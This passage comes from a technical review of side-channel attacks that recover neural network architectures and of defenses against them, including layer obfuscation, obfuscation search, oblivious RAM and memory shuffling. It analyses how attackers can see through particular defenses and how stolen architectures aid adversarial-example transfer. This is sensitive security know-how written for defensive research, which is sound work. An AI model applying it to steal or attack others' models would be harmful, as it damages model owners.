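The larger overhead did not provide more protection. The LER of 0.64 is about a quarter of Li and colleagues' result for ResNet-18, although the test conditions differed. A result for one network and GPU may not hold for another, so an owner would have to measure both the LER and the latency again.

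### Many versions of one network, or many networks behind one version

ReDLock makes three yes-or-no decisions per layer, so it can produce $2^{54}$ versions of an 18-layer network, or about 18 quadrillion, before counting the different ways to split a layer. An attacker doesn't have to search through them as if they were possible passwords, because the version the owner chose, called the mask, is running on the GPU, where an observer can read it. The attacker only has to work out which original network the mask came from.

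Security therefore depends on how many originals could plausibly have produced the observed mask. Information theory has a precise way to write this. Let $A$ be the original architecture and $M$ the mask, and let $H$ measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The uncertainty that remains for an attacker who has seen the mask is

$$H(A \mid M) = H(A) + H(M \mid A) - H(M)$$

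$H(A)$ is the attacker's uncertainty about the architecture before the attack. $H(M \mid A)$ is the randomness the tool adds, which is 54 bits in the example if every decision leads to a different mask. $H(M)$ is the total variety of masks the attacker might see. If an attacker can tell from the mask which decisions the tool made, each extra coin flip adds one bit to both $H(M \mid A)$ and $H(M)$. The two additions cancel out, and the attacker's remaining uncertainty is zero no matter how many coins the tool flips.

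A simpler, hypothetical tool shows how much depends on what the added layers look like. It flips a coin after each original layer and, on heads, inserts one layer that does nothing. A 10-layer network then has 1,024 possible masks. If the tool inserts five layers, the attacker sees 15.

- If the attacker can recognize the inserted layers, deleting them leaves exactly one possible original.
- If the inserted layers look real, and all 15 layers differ from one another, there are 987 possible originals. The attacker knows only that the first layer is real and that no two inserted layers are next to each other.
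- If all 15 layers look the same, it doesn't matter which ones the attacker deletes. The original must have been a chain of 8 to 15 identical layers, so there are only eight possibilities.

Most of the 987 possibilities would be networks that no designer would build, so the attacker can start with those that resemble known networks.

The changes that NeurObfuscator and ReDLock make are often easy to recognize. A deepening or skipping layer always has as many output channels as input channels, so any convolution that changes the number must come from the original network, unless the tool has also split or widened a layer there. Filter size can also reveal an added layer. All 13 convolutions in VGG-16 have 3 × 3 filters, so the 1 × 1 deepening layers that Li and colleagues prefer would stand out. They would be harder to spot in ResNet-50, which already has many 1 × 1 convolutions.

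A skipping layer puts a shortcut around a single convolution. VGG has no shortcuts, and those in ResNet-18 go around two convolutions. An output-wise split leaves two or four convolutions of equal size that read the same input, and the attacker can merge them. If the original network did have separate branches there, the attacker loses almost nothing by merging them, because one large convolution can compute everything the branches could.

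An attacker can use these clues knowing only the architecture of the mask. Some observers can also see signs that a layer does nothing. Shrivastava and Sarangi, whose attacker can watch individual memory accesses, give two examples. In the first, a defense added 784 dummy writes to the 1,568 real ones in the first layer of a small VGG-16. The attacker could remove the dummies because the next layer never read them. In the second, the network did read the dummy data, but some values stayed the same when the processor wrote them again, which the attacker could notice even though the data was encrypted. A skipping layer adds zeros to its input, so it might be detectable in the same way if the result overwrites the input. A co-located observer who sees only the amount of traffic would miss this clue.

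Shrivastava and Sarangi, who were promoting a rival defense, report that such methods broke all six earlier defenses they considered, including NeurObfuscator, with at most 60,000 runs of the network. They estimate that this would take 8 to 10 hours on a real chip.

An owner can make added layers harder to identify by choosing ones that resemble the rest of the network. In VGG-16, nine of the 13 convolutions have equal numbers of input and output channels, so an inserted 3 × 3 layer of the same size would blend in. But that layer does nine times as many multiplications as a 1 × 1 layer. The fastest additions are often the most conspicuous, and a search that rewards a high LER at low latency does not penalize them for being conspicuous.

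A high LER can go together with very little ambiguity. When Ahmadi and colleagues ran NeuroUnlock against *DNN-Alias*, their 2023 defense, it lowered the average LER on standard networks from 1.8 to 0.9, compared with 0.31 for NeurObfuscator. (Their introduction gives 1.1 instead of 0.9.) By their own rule of thumb, this is close to safe. But the masks were very close to the originals, so an attacker who could read the traces correctly would hardly need a translator. It is also unclear whether the translator was trained on examples from DNN-Alias. The 2023 paper doesn't say that it was, and no longer lists the obfuscation tool among the things the attacker has.

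### Informed attackers and other side channels

Few researchers have repeated this kind of test on architecture obfuscation, but several have tried it on related defenses. *Defensive ML* (2023), for example, trains a neural network to generate noise, then tests the noise against attackers who trained with it present. It does this for two side channels, competition for memory and a computer's power consumption.

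The other examples in this part concern physical channels. The attacker measures a chip's power consumption to try to recover the network's weights or input images, and often already knows the architecture. The results don't carry over directly to a program that shares a GPU, but they show what can happen when an attacker knows how a defense works.

An obfuscation that never changes is the easiest for an attacker to learn. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) considers an attacker who shares a reprogrammable chip with a neural network and tries to classify the images the network is processing. The paper's defense replaces every pixel value according to a fixed table. At the strongest setting, one of the attacker's models classified 45.5% of the images correctly, and brief retraining on altered images raised this to 56.5%.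 The other four models improved by 2 to 6 percentage points. The defense harmed the network it was protecting far more than it harmed the attack, reducing the accuracy of a VGG-19 from 72.4% to 2.4% at the same setting. Etim and colleagues conclude that a robust defense would have to be random or depend on the input.

Randomness alone may not be enough, though. In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) attacked MACPruning, a 2025 defense that protects a network's first-layer weights by randomly skipping some multiplications. To keep the network accurate, MACPruning always processes the most important pixels and skips each of the others with a set probability (one half in this test). Because of the skipping, traces from different runs no longer line up, so the attacker can't easily combine them.

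Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version of the defense, since the original code was not public, and ran a very small network with it on a microcontroller. With 50,000 power traces, a standard attack recovered only 3 of 25 important weights. An attacker who knew the design recovered 24. The program follows a different path depending on whether a pixel is important, unimportant but processed, or unimportant and skipped, and each path leaves a recognizable pattern in the power trace. The attacker used these patterns to extract the important multiplications from the traces and realign them.

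Casalino and colleagues argue that a more careful program wouldn't solve the problem. Even if processing an important pixel looked exactly like processing an unimportant one, the important pixels would still appear in every run, while an unimportant one has less than a one in a million chance of appearing in all of 20 runs. The attacker could therefore find the important pixels by looking for multiplications that the program never skips. They describe this second attack but did not carry it out. The weakness arises because the network must stay accurate, much as a deepening layer must have equal numbers of input and output channels because it has to preserve the network's output.

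Another defense shuffles the order in which a layer uses its weights, with a new order for every run. In *BlackJack*, Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) calculated that a neuron with 64 weights has so many possible orders that an attacker would need about $10^{90}$ times as many traces. On a small network without shuffling, 100 traces had been enough to recover all the weights. But the team also found that the usual shuffling software leaks the order. For each swap, the program divides a random number to choose which weight to move, and the power consumption during the division reveals the numbers involved. An attacker can use those numbers to put the pieces of the trace back in their original order.

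Ganesan and colleagues therefore moved the shuffling into a special circuit, which added 0.56% to the latency. Existing chips don't have this circuit, so Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, fixed the software version. They compute the swaps without a division that would reveal them. This takes 4% longer than ordinary software shuffling for a layer with 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for one with 1,000.

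If the trace no longer reveals the order, this defense has the ambiguity that ReDLock lacks, because the attacker has to consider a huge number of orders for every run. But it protects only the weights, because shuffling doesn't change the number of multiplications or neurons in a layer, so an observer could still work out its size.

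## What a recovered architecture is worth, 2022

The layer error rate measures how far a recovered architecture is from the true one, but an attacker wants a network that works. NeurObfuscator, by Li and colleagues, left two tests for future work: how accurate a network becomes if an attacker builds it from the mask and trains it, and how often images that fool this network also fool the original. In 2022, two papers took up these questions and got conflicting results. ObfuNAS, by Zhou and colleagues, found that NeurObfuscator's masks often train to a higher accuracy than the originals, while NeuroUnlock, by Ahmadi and colleagues, reported that a NeurObfuscator mask learned nothing when trained.

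### A mask that beats the original

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network from NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of about 423,000 small image classifiers and their measured accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network classifies 77.2% of the test images correctly. A mask chosen only for how much it differs from this network can reach 93.02% when trained from scratch, so an attacker who stole it would get a much better architecture than the one the owner was hiding.

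This can happen because most of NeurObfuscator's changes come from architecture search, where researchers use them to improve networks. A wider or deeper network has more weights to train and is often more accurate.

The example is extreme, though, since few owners would bother to hide a network with an accuracy of 77.2%. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) provides a public recipe that reaches 94% in 3.29 seconds and 96% in 46.3 seconds on one NVIDIA A100. For their main tests, Zhou and colleagues chose networks more worth stealing. These were Pareto-optimal, meaning no other network in the same collection is more accurate without also needing more FLOPs.

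### Searching for the mask that trains worst

ObfuNAS searches for the mask that would be least useful to an attacker. If $\Omega$ is the set of possible masks and $\tau$ is the largest number of FLOPs the owner will accept, it looks for

$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi \in \Omega}{\arg\min}\; \mathrm{Acc}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{FLOPs}(\pi) < \tau$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(\pi)$ is the accuracy that mask $\pi$ reaches after training. The owner's network keeps its original accuracy, as with NeurObfuscator.

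Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who reads the mask perfectly and can train it as well as the owner could, on similar data. This is a stricter test than Li and colleagues used, since much of NeurObfuscator's measured protection seems to have come from predictors' errors on the trace. A mask that trains badly would protect the owner even against an attacker who reads it correctly.

ObfuNAS can make seven changes. Widening, deepening and filter enlargement work much as they do in NeurObfuscator. The other four either replace an operation with a convolution or add a connection.

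Average pooling, which replaces each small patch of a channel with its average, has no weights to train, but a convolution can do the same calculation. For a 2 × 2 patch containing 4, 8, 0 and 4, the average is 4, and a filter with four weights of 1/4 gives 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4. (Any filters between different channels must be zero, because pooling treats each channel separately.) The owner sets these weights directly, but an attacker who trains the mask starts from random weights and may never find ones as good. ObfuNAS can also replace a shortcut with a convolution that copies its input, which removes a direct connection that would have made a deep network easier to train.

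An added shortcut works differently. Suppose that two layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ both read the input $x$, and the network adds up their outputs. The owner feeds the first layer's output into the second layer as well, but multiplies it by $s = 0$:

$$y = W_1x + W_2(x + s\,W_1x)$$

With $x = 1$, $W_1 = 2$ and $W_2 = 3$, the owner's network still outputs 2 + 3 = 5. The attacker sees a shortcut but not that $s = 0$, so trains a network with $s = 1$, which would output 2 + 3 × (1 + 2) = 11 with the same weights. The last change is similar, but puts a layer with all-zero weights on the added connection, as NeurObfuscator's skipping does.

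Zhou and colleagues argue that such a shortcut makes training harder because the best adjustment to $W_1$ now depends on $W_2$, and vice versa. But any two consecutive layers depend on each other in this way, and networks with many such layers train successfully. The case for added shortcuts therefore rests on the measured accuracy.

One of the test networks uses the swish activation function, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which would normally rule out deepening for the same reason as the sigmoid. Zhou and colleagues therefore give the inserted layer a fake swish that calculates $t = 1 + e^{-x}$ and then $x \cdot t/t$, which equals $x$. The fake version uses the same kinds of operations as the real function, so it should take about as long to run. The owner would have to make sure the compiler doesn't simplify $t/t$ to 1.

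### Results on three benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested ObfuNAS on three collections of networks. NAS-Bench-101 contains accuracies measured after training. NAS-Bench-301 covers about $10^{18}$ architectures for CIFAR-10, too many to train, so it uses a model to predict their accuracy. AlphaNet is a large ImageNet network that contains smaller networks sharing its weights.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for an attacker who trains the mask instead of the original. These tests had no limit on FLOPs.

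| Collection | Networks tested | ObfuNAS: accuracy | ObfuNAS: extra FLOPs | NeurObfuscator: accuracy | NeurObfuscator: extra FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | 3 | −2.61 to −0.73 | 0–14% | −0.14 to +2.50 | 19–437% |
| NAS-Bench-301 | 4 | −1.35 to −1.01 | 20–50% | −0.05 to +0.01 | 2–6% |
| AlphaNet | 8 | −0.37 to +0.16 | 12–39% | +0.18 to +0.63 | 39–79% |

(For one network in NAS-Bench-301, the main results give NeurObfuscator's mask an accuracy of 95.65%, which would be a gain of almost a point. This is probably a misprint for 94.65%, the figure in a separate test with the same FLOP count.)

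The largest drop in accuracy, from 89.63% to 87.02%, was for a network in NAS-Bench-101. Adding shortcuts alone lowered its accuracy by 1.45 points without any extra FLOPs, and combining them with other changes lowered it by 2.61 points with 14% more FLOPs. For the other two networks in this collection, the best mask only added shortcuts. On NAS-Bench-301, nearly all of the drop came from replacing pooling and shortcuts with convolutions.

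A shortcut counted as "no extra FLOPs" can still take extra time, because the GPU has to read another block of numbers and add it to the input. Zhou and colleagues counted FLOPs and did not measure latency.

On AlphaNet, where only widening, deepening and filter enlargement were possible, the masks were on average about as accurate as the originals. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlphaNet's shortcuts make even larger networks easy to train, and that its shared weights already suit both small and large versions. But AlphaNet's developers had already trained those shared weights, so the result doesn't show how well an attacker would do by training a mask from scratch.

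A drop of one or two points is small compared with what an attacker might gain by experimenting. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the mask as found, but an adaptive attacker could try leaving out suspicious shortcuts or turning convolutions back into pooling. A NAS-Bench-101 network repeats one block with at most nine connections, so there are at most $2^9 = 512$ ways to keep or remove them. The attacker could also give each shortcut a multiplier that training can reduce to zero. The mask could then compute exactly what the original does, and the owner's only protection would be the difficulty of finding the right weights.

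The search would also be harder for owners than it was in these experiments, where Zhou and colleagues could look up or quickly estimate each mask's accuracy. For a new architecture outside these collections, the owner would have to train many masks or build a reliable predictor first.

### How fair was the comparison with NeurObfuscator?

Zhou and colleagues left NeurObfuscator's selective fusion and schedule modification out of their test. This is reasonable for an attacker who recovers the architecture perfectly, because neither change alters the network that the attacker would train. But both are among the tool's most effective ways to make the trace hard to read, so the test is weak evidence about an attacker who has to work from a real trace. On NAS-Bench-301, the FLOP counts for NeurObfuscator are identical to those for filter enlargement alone. Filter enlargement was probably the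 only one of the tool's eight changes that the benchmark allowed.

The missing limit on FLOPs matters even more. NeurObfuscator's mask for the smallest NAS-Bench-101 network was 2.50 points more accurate than the original but needed 5.4 times as many FLOPs. Li and colleagues designed the tool for latency budgets of a few percent, so an owner with such a budget could hardly use that mask. Zhou and colleagues' headline claim that ObfuNAS is 4.7% better seems to come from a similar case. One network lost 2.61 points with ObfuNAS and gained 2.10 with NeurObfuscator, a difference of about 4.7 points, but NeurObfuscator's mask needed 4.3 times the original FLOPs.

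It is also strange to judge these architectures by accuracy alone, because Zhou and colleagues selected them for their accuracy at a given number of FLOPs. By that standard, most of NeurObfuscator's masks are not worth stealing. The mask for the smallest NAS-Bench-101 network reaches 87.11% with 203 million FLOPs per image, while the next network in the test reaches 89.63% with 129 million. In AlphaNet, all eight masks are more accurate than their originals, but six of them are less accurate than another of the eight originals that also takes less computation. An attacker who stole one of these six masks would get a network that works well but is less efficient than one already public.

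The objection to measuring only architectural difference still holds, because the LER doesn't measure whether a mask is a good network. But these experiments don't show that NeurObfuscator, run within its usual budget, gives attackers a better architecture than the original.

### The mask that did not train

Ahmadi and colleagues trained several versions of VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 images, using the original network's outputs as labels. The original architecture reached about 70% accuracy, and the one that NeuroUnlock's translator recovered from the obfuscated network came within 1.4% of that. The architecture obfuscated by ReDLock learned more slowly. The one obfuscated by NeurObfuscator stayed near 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes, for all 30 passes through the data.

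This result comes from one network and one training method, so it doesn't show that NeurObfuscator generally does what ObfuNAS tries to do, and far more effectively. The training method also seems to have been weak. In *DeepSteal* (2021), an attack that recovers weights from memory, an ordinary VGG-11 reached 89.96% on CIFAR-10, and a substitute with the same architecture reached 70.9% after training on only 4,096 images, about 8% of the training set. Ahmadi and colleagues' original network did no better than that substitute.

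An accuracy of exactly chance level usually means that training failed to start, not that the architecture is slightly worse. Training adjusts each layer using an error signal that passes back through all the later layers. In a long chain of layers without shortcuts, such as VGG-11, this signal can fade or grow out of control. Deepening lengthens the chain and also puts two convolutions in a row before the next batch normalization, which would normally keep the values in a manageable range. A lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment) or different starting weights might have solved the problem. Ahmadi and colleagues report only one learning rate, 0.001, but a real attacker whose network had learned nothing would try others.

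The networks that Zhou and colleagues tested were much less likely to fail in this way. Every mask had to belong to the same collection as the original, so it couldn't be much longer or more unusual than networks already trained or modeled. Zhou and colleagues also included filter enlargement and, on AlphaNet, widening in their version of NeurObfuscator, whereas Ahmadi and colleagues used only the changes that disguise the layer sequence.

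The number of changes probably doesn't explain the failure. ReDLock makes many more changes than NeurObfuscator, judging by its latency, and its mask still learned. A more likely cause seems to be something about that particular NeurObfuscator mask, or about how Ahmadi and colleagues rebuilt it. Repeating the test with several masks and learning rates would help settle this.

### Fooling the original network with a substitute

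The other use of a stolen architecture is to train a substitute and find altered images that also fool the original. Ahmadi and colleagues tried this against VGG-11:

| Network used to alter the images | Share that fooled VGG-11 |
|---|---|
| The original VGG-11 | 98% |
| ResNet-34 (public) | 88% |
| Architecture recovered from NeurObfuscator | 75% |
| Inception-V3 (public) | 48% |
| Architecture recovered from ReDLock | 40% |
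| GoogLeNet (public) | 14% |
| NeurObfuscator's mask | 0.3% |
| ReDLock's mask | 0.3% |

They conclude that obfuscation can protect against these attacks and that undoing it makes them a threat again. But an attacker who ignored the side channel and used a public ResNet-34 would have succeeded 88% of the time, more often than with the recovered architecture. Hiding the architecture therefore gave the owner almost no protection against a sensible attacker in this test.

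The 0.3% figure for NeurObfuscator's mask applies only to an attacker who relies on a substitute that has learned nothing and so can't show which changes to an image matter. The substitute's answers would match the original's only about 10% of the time, so the attacker would notice the problem before altering any images and could switch to a public network.

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. Ahmadi and colleagues write that they combined several networks, including ResNet-34, into an ensemble to make the altered images more likely to work. If ResNet-34 alone fools VGG-11 88% of the time, an ensemble that includes it should do far better than 0.3%. They also give an average of 51.7% for the recovered architecture alongside the 75%, without explaining what they averaged. If 51.7% is the fairer figure, the recovered architecture was barely better than Inception-V3.

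The 98% seems to come from using the original network itself, including its weights. A co-located observer doesn't have those weights, so the figure doesn't measure what the architecture is worth either. A VGG-11 that the attacker trained from scratch would be a better comparison, but Ahmadi and colleagues don't report a success rate for one.

### When the exact architecture helps

The extracted architecture was more useful in the DeepSniffer experiment, where attacks on a ResNet-18 that used it succeeded 75.9% of the time, about three times the best rate with networks from other families. But Hu and colleagues succeeded 43% of the time using four public networks from the ResNet family, from ResNet-34 to ResNet-152. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing the family, which an attacker might guess.

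Their attack was also harder than the one on VGG-11. It was targeted, meaning the original network had to give a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, and it used images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Ahmadi and colleagues counted any misclassification as a success and used only ten classes. The exact architecture may matter more when the attacker needs a specific mistake.

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, tested how well altered images transfer between 69 ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy, counting any misclassification. Their score is the natural logarithm of the percentage of images that fool the other network, averaged over both directions. Converting their average scores back to percentages gives a rough idea of the success rates:

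| Pair of networks | Average score | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same ResNet-50 architecture, different starting weights | 4.23 | 69% |
| Same ResNet-50 architecture, different training methods | 3.27 | 26% |
| Different architectures | 2.73 | 15% |

The exact architecture is therefore valuable to an attacker who also trains it much as the owner did. Most of the advantage disappears if the training methods differ, and an attacker can't learn the owner's method from a side channel that reveals only the architecture.

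Hwang and colleagues also found that broad design choices, such as whether a network uses convolutions or is a transformer, affected transfer more than details such as the type of convolution. This weakens the case for NeurObfuscator's approach, because splitting layers or inserting extra ones changes the details but not the broad design. However, the relationship between similarity and transfer is not simple. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) predicted the success of some attacks with over 90% accuracy from the similarity of two networks, but their results varied with the part of the data they used.

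The attacker's training data matters too. *DeepSteal* includes a substitute for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that had the correct architecture but only 8% of the training images. Its accuracy was 72.68%, compared with 93.16% for the original. The original correctly classified 62.58% of the images altered with this substitute, but only 20.47% of those altered with a public Inception-V1. When the attacker also had part of the original's weights, the original classified only about 1% or 2% of the altered images correctly. An attacker with little data therefore gains much more from stealing weights than from learning the architecture.

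### Architectures that resist reuse

Later researchers still wanted architectures that were hard for a thief to use, but no longer relied on disguising an existing network's trace. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2024), in *ArchLock*, searched for architectures that do well on the owner's task but adapt poorly to others. This reduced performance on other tasks by up to 30% in one collection of networks and up to 50% in another, while reducing it on the original task by less than 2%.

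*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) goes further and assumes that the attacker has the weights. The method replaces some layers with deep stacks of small layers, which take much more resources to train than to run. This keeps most of the model's abilities but makes fine-tuning (further training for a new purpose) unstable and memory-intensive, even for attackers who adapt to the defense. The model also runs somewhat slower in normal use.

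An owner who is mainly worried about altered images could also choose an architecture that is harder to fool with images altered using other networks. *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability* (2021) describes a search for unusual networks that respond to image changes differently from a reference ResNet-34. The resulting networks were about as accurate as the ResNet-34, and they resisted images altered using ResNet-18, VGG, DenseNet and SqueezeNet, while the ResNet-34 was still fooled. Hiding the architecture would probably be more useful for such a network than for a VGG-11, because an attacker could not simply download a similar one.

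## Hiding memory traffic, 2019 to 2024

NeurObfuscator and ObfuNAS change the network, and the hardware runs it as usual. Other researchers kept the network unchanged and altered how it uses memory, so that an observer sees misleading addresses or amounts of data. Most of them defended against a different attacker, one who watches the connection between a processor and its memory chips. They trusted the processor, which encrypts all the data it sends. But the addresses travel unencrypted, because the memory chips need them to store the data in the right place.

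*Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, 2019) describes how Hua, Zhang and Suh used memory addresses in a 2018 attack. Each layer writes its output to memory, and the next layer reads it back. When the processor first reads an address the current layer has written, the attacker knows a new layer has begun. The number of addresses the layer wrote gives the size of its output, and the addresses the processor reads but never writes hold the weights.

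For the convolution from 64 to 128 channels in the earlier examples, the attacker would count 802,816 inputs, 1,605,632 outputs and 73,728 weights. Few plausible layers fit all three numbers. A layer with 16 input and 32 output channels, each 224 × 224, would also fit if its filters were 12 × 12, but it would need four times as many multiplications, so the attacker could rule it out from the running time. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the attack left only 24 candidates for AlexNet, an early image classifier.

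### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM, or ORAM, is the standard way to hide addresses. It keeps moving data so that the addresses reveal nothing about which item the processor requested. The simplest version reads and rewrites the whole memory for every request, which is far too slow. *Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) introduced a much faster version that arranges the memory as a tree.

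Take a small tree with one bucket at the top, two in the middle and four at the bottom, numbered 1 to 4. Each bucket holds a few encrypted blocks of data, and the processor fills any empty places with dummy blocks. A private table assigns every block to a random bottom bucket, and the block can be anywhere on the path from the top to that bucket. Suppose the processor wants block A, which the table assigns to bucket 3:

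1. The processor reads all three buckets on the path to bucket 3 and finds A in one of them.
2. It assigns A to a new random bottom bucket, say bucket 1.
3. It encrypts everything afresh and writes the three buckets back. The paths to buckets 1 and 3 share only the top bucket, so A has to go there. If the top bucket is full, A waits in a small private store called the stash.

If the processor wants A again, it reads the path to bucket 1. The observer has now seen two random paths, which would have been just as likely if the second request had been for block B. Stefanov and colleagues prove that any two series of requests look alike if they have the same length. Averaging many traces doesn't help the observer, because every path is random and independent of the block.

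The observer can still count the requests and see when they happen. Stefanov and colleagues explicitly leave timing out of their guarantee, which matters for neural networks because different layers use memory at different rates. In one set of tests, *DNNCloak* (Che and Wang, 2022) reports an average of 95 memory accesses per millisecond in convolution layers and 32 in pooling layers. ORAM would multiply both rates, but the change between them might still show where a layer ends. The processor could prevent this by sending requests at a constant rate, filling the gaps with dummy requests that each take as long as a real one. The observer would then learn only the total number of requests for the whole network. To hide the total as well, the processor would have to keep sending dummy requests after the network had finished.

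The usual estimate is that ORAM makes a program about ten times slower. Ahmadi and colleagues give this figure for latency, citing *GhostRider* (Liu, Harris and colleagues, 2015), a compiler and processor design for private computing in the cloud. Hu and colleagues write that ORAM can increase memory traffic up to tenfold. They consider this impractical for GPUs because GPUs depend heavily on fast memory. Neither team ran ORAM on a neural network.

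The number of accesses can grow much more than tenfold. In *Path ORAM*, each request reads and writes about $2Z\log_2 N$ blocks, where $N$ is the number of blocks in memory and $Z$ is the number per bucket, typically 4. With a million blocks, that is about 160 per request. If the private table is too large to fit on the chip, it also needs its own ORAM. In *Palermo*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2024) calculate that one access to a 16-gigabyte memory becomes 576 accesses with Path ORAM and 470 with the later Ring ORAM. Programs normally slow down by less than this because the cache handles many of their requests. A network that constantly reads new data from memory would benefit less from the cache.

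Ye and colleagues found that Ring ORAM used less than 30% of the available memory bandwidth, because each step had to wait for earlier ones. In simulations, a new controller that overlaps the steps made Ring ORAM 2.8 times as fast. Weaker security guarantees also reduce the slowdown. *Flat ORAM* (2017) slowed memory-intensive programs by a factor of about 3, but it hides only writes, so an attacker who can see reads would still learn a lot about a network.

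Another way to save time is to exploit the predictability of a network's memory accesses. *LAORAM* (2021) does this for training recommendation systems, where the table entries needed are known in advance. An image classifier is even more predictable, since it normally uses memory in the same order for every image. ORAM also hides more than the owner of such a network needs, because it hides every address, including those that don't reveal the architecture.

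### Shuffling data around layer boundaries

Liu and colleagues therefore hide only the accesses near each layer boundary. They assume the attacker is a customer who runs the network on their own machine. This attacker can see every address the processor accesses, when it does so, and whether it reads or writes, but can't see inside the processor.

Liu and colleagues' main tool is an oblivious shuffle, which rearranges data in memory without revealing the new order. In the simplest version, the processor reads addresses 1 to 1,000 in order, rearranges the data on the chip, and writes it back to the same addresses in order. The attacker sees the same sequence of addresses whatever the new arrangement is, and encryption hides which item went where. Liu and colleagues use a version called the Melbourne shuffle, which needs much less space on the chip. After a shuffle, each request takes one memory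 access, so using every item in a memory of size $N$ takes a number of accesses proportional to $N$, compared with at least $N \log N$ for ORAM.

For each boundary between layers, the processor picks a random starting point shortly before it and shuffles all the data the network will use in the next 64 to 512 clock cycles. When the next layer starts reading the previous layer's output, the attacker can't match the new addresses with the old ones. The attacker knows only that the boundary is somewhere in this window.

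The design also scatters all the data across memory once, before the network runs, so that inputs and weights no longer occupy separate, contiguous areas. This address randomization adds no memory accesses. The processor also makes dummy accesses, reading and writing every shuffled address once, so the attacker learns only an upper limit on the real number of accesses in the window.

Liu and colleagues tested the defense in their own simulator, on four small networks with 4 to 8 layers and images between 28 × 28 and 64 × 64 pixels. With all three parts in place, the extra memory accesses were:

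| Length of window (clock cycles) | Average overhead | Range across the four networks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.5% | 1.8–9.3% |
| 128 | 11.2% | 3.1–26.4% |
| 256 | 16.6% | 6.8–38.0% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 17.2–87.6% |

These are memory accesses and not latency, although Liu and colleagues argue that memory accesses largely determine a network's speed.

To measure security, they wrote a new attack for an adaptive attacker who knows which parts of the defense are in use. The attack tries every possible position for each boundary and lists the architectures that fit. Without a defense, it listed between 1 and 8 architectures per network. With all three parts in use, the number rose by many orders of magnitude, and each doubling of the window's length multiplied it again.

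The defense would probably be much weaker for a large network. Liu and colleagues point out that its overhead depends on the size of the window relative to the layer, so it is lower for larger layers. But the window also hides a smaller share of a larger layer. In the example convolution, each output channel has 12,544 numbers. Two windows of 512 cycles, one at each end of the layer, leave the attacker uncertain about roughly 1,000 of the 1.6 million outputs. That is less than a tenth of a channel, so an attacker who knows the width and height of the grid could still work out that there are 128 channels.

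An attacker could also narrow the window by observing repeated runs. Every window contains the boundary, so if the processor picks a new starting point each time, the boundary must lie where all the windows overlap. After 100 runs with 512-cycle windows, the overlap would be about 10 cycles long on average. The owner could avoid this by choosing each window once and reusing it.

Che and Wang object that shuffling can't hide that one layer reads what another has written. This is mostly right, because the next layer reads most of its input after the window has ended. They also write that the shuffling needs a huge table of addresses, but this seems mistaken, since Liu and colleagues calculate each new address with a cipher, much as DNNCloak does.

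### False boundaries in DNNCloak

DNNCloak, which Che and Wang published in 2022, adds false layer boundaries instead of hiding the real ones. It protects a neural network accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks. Che and Wang assume that the accelerator and the main processor can be trusted, and that the attacker attaches a probe to the memory connection.

The first part of the design, the Layer Divider, splits a layer's input image into pieces and processes each as a separate sublayer. Each sublayer also reads the previous sublayer's output and writes it again, which looks like the start of a new layer. The Layer Shrinker keeps a randomly chosen amount of each output in a small on-chip buffer, so the attacker sees less data than the layer produces. The Layer Obfuscator adds dummy accesses to pooling layers until they use memory as intensively as convolutions. A cipher scrambles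 the addresses in fewer than three clock cycles per access.

Che and Wang recorded the memory accesses of VGG-16, VGG-19, AlexNet and the small network LeNet on an ordinary processor, then replayed them in USIMM, a memory simulator. With an average of 32 sublayers per layer and a 32-kilobyte buffer, the three parts of DNNCloak that hide the architecture increased memory time by 26%. The paper's headline figure is a 14% decrease, because the full design also removes the smallest 40% of the weights, which reduces the amount of data read. An owner could remove those weights without using the rest of DNNCloak, so 26% is a better estimate of how much hiding the architecture adds to memory time.

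They measured security by counting the architectures that an attacker would have to consider for AlexNet, and by training the network with its extra sublayers on a set of images with 100 classes:

| Average sublayers per layer | Possible architectures | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 24 | 57.30% |
| 8 | $5.53 \times 10^{8}$ | 43.56% |
| 16 | $8.94 \times 10^{10}$ | 11.56% |
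| 32 | $1.28 \times 10^{13}$ | 0.91% |

The large numbers match a simple formula. AlexNet has eight layers with weights, so 32 sublayers per layer make 256 in total, with 255 boundaries between them. Seven of these boundaries are real, and the number of ways to choose 7 out of 255 is

$$\binom{255}{7} \approx 1.28 \times 10^{13}$$

The same calculation gives the other two large numbers and assumes that every choice is equally plausible, but the weights probably reveal the real boundaries. All the sublayers of one layer use the same filters. The accelerator reads these filters once, at the start of the real layer, if they fit on the chip, and otherwise rereads the same addresses for every sublayer. In both cases an attacker could use these reads to group the sublayers, even with scrambled addresses, because the accelerator never writes to the addresses that hold weights. Che and Wang did not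 test such an attack.

The low accuracy in the last row is about what random guessing would give. It applies only to an attacker who trains all 256 sublayers as if they were real layers, without merging any of them.

### Why repeated observation defeats added traffic

Shrivastava and Sarangi designed NeuroPlug for specialized chips called neural processing units (NPUs). They assume a stronger attacker than Che and Wang do. The attacker could be the operating system, a malicious program or someone with physical access to the memory. The attacker can time every memory access, run the network as often as they like on inputs of their choice, and know the chip's full design, but can't change the data in memory. Shrivastava and Sarangi don't consider power measurements. They also leave out cache attacks, because the NPU doesn't use the main processor's caches.

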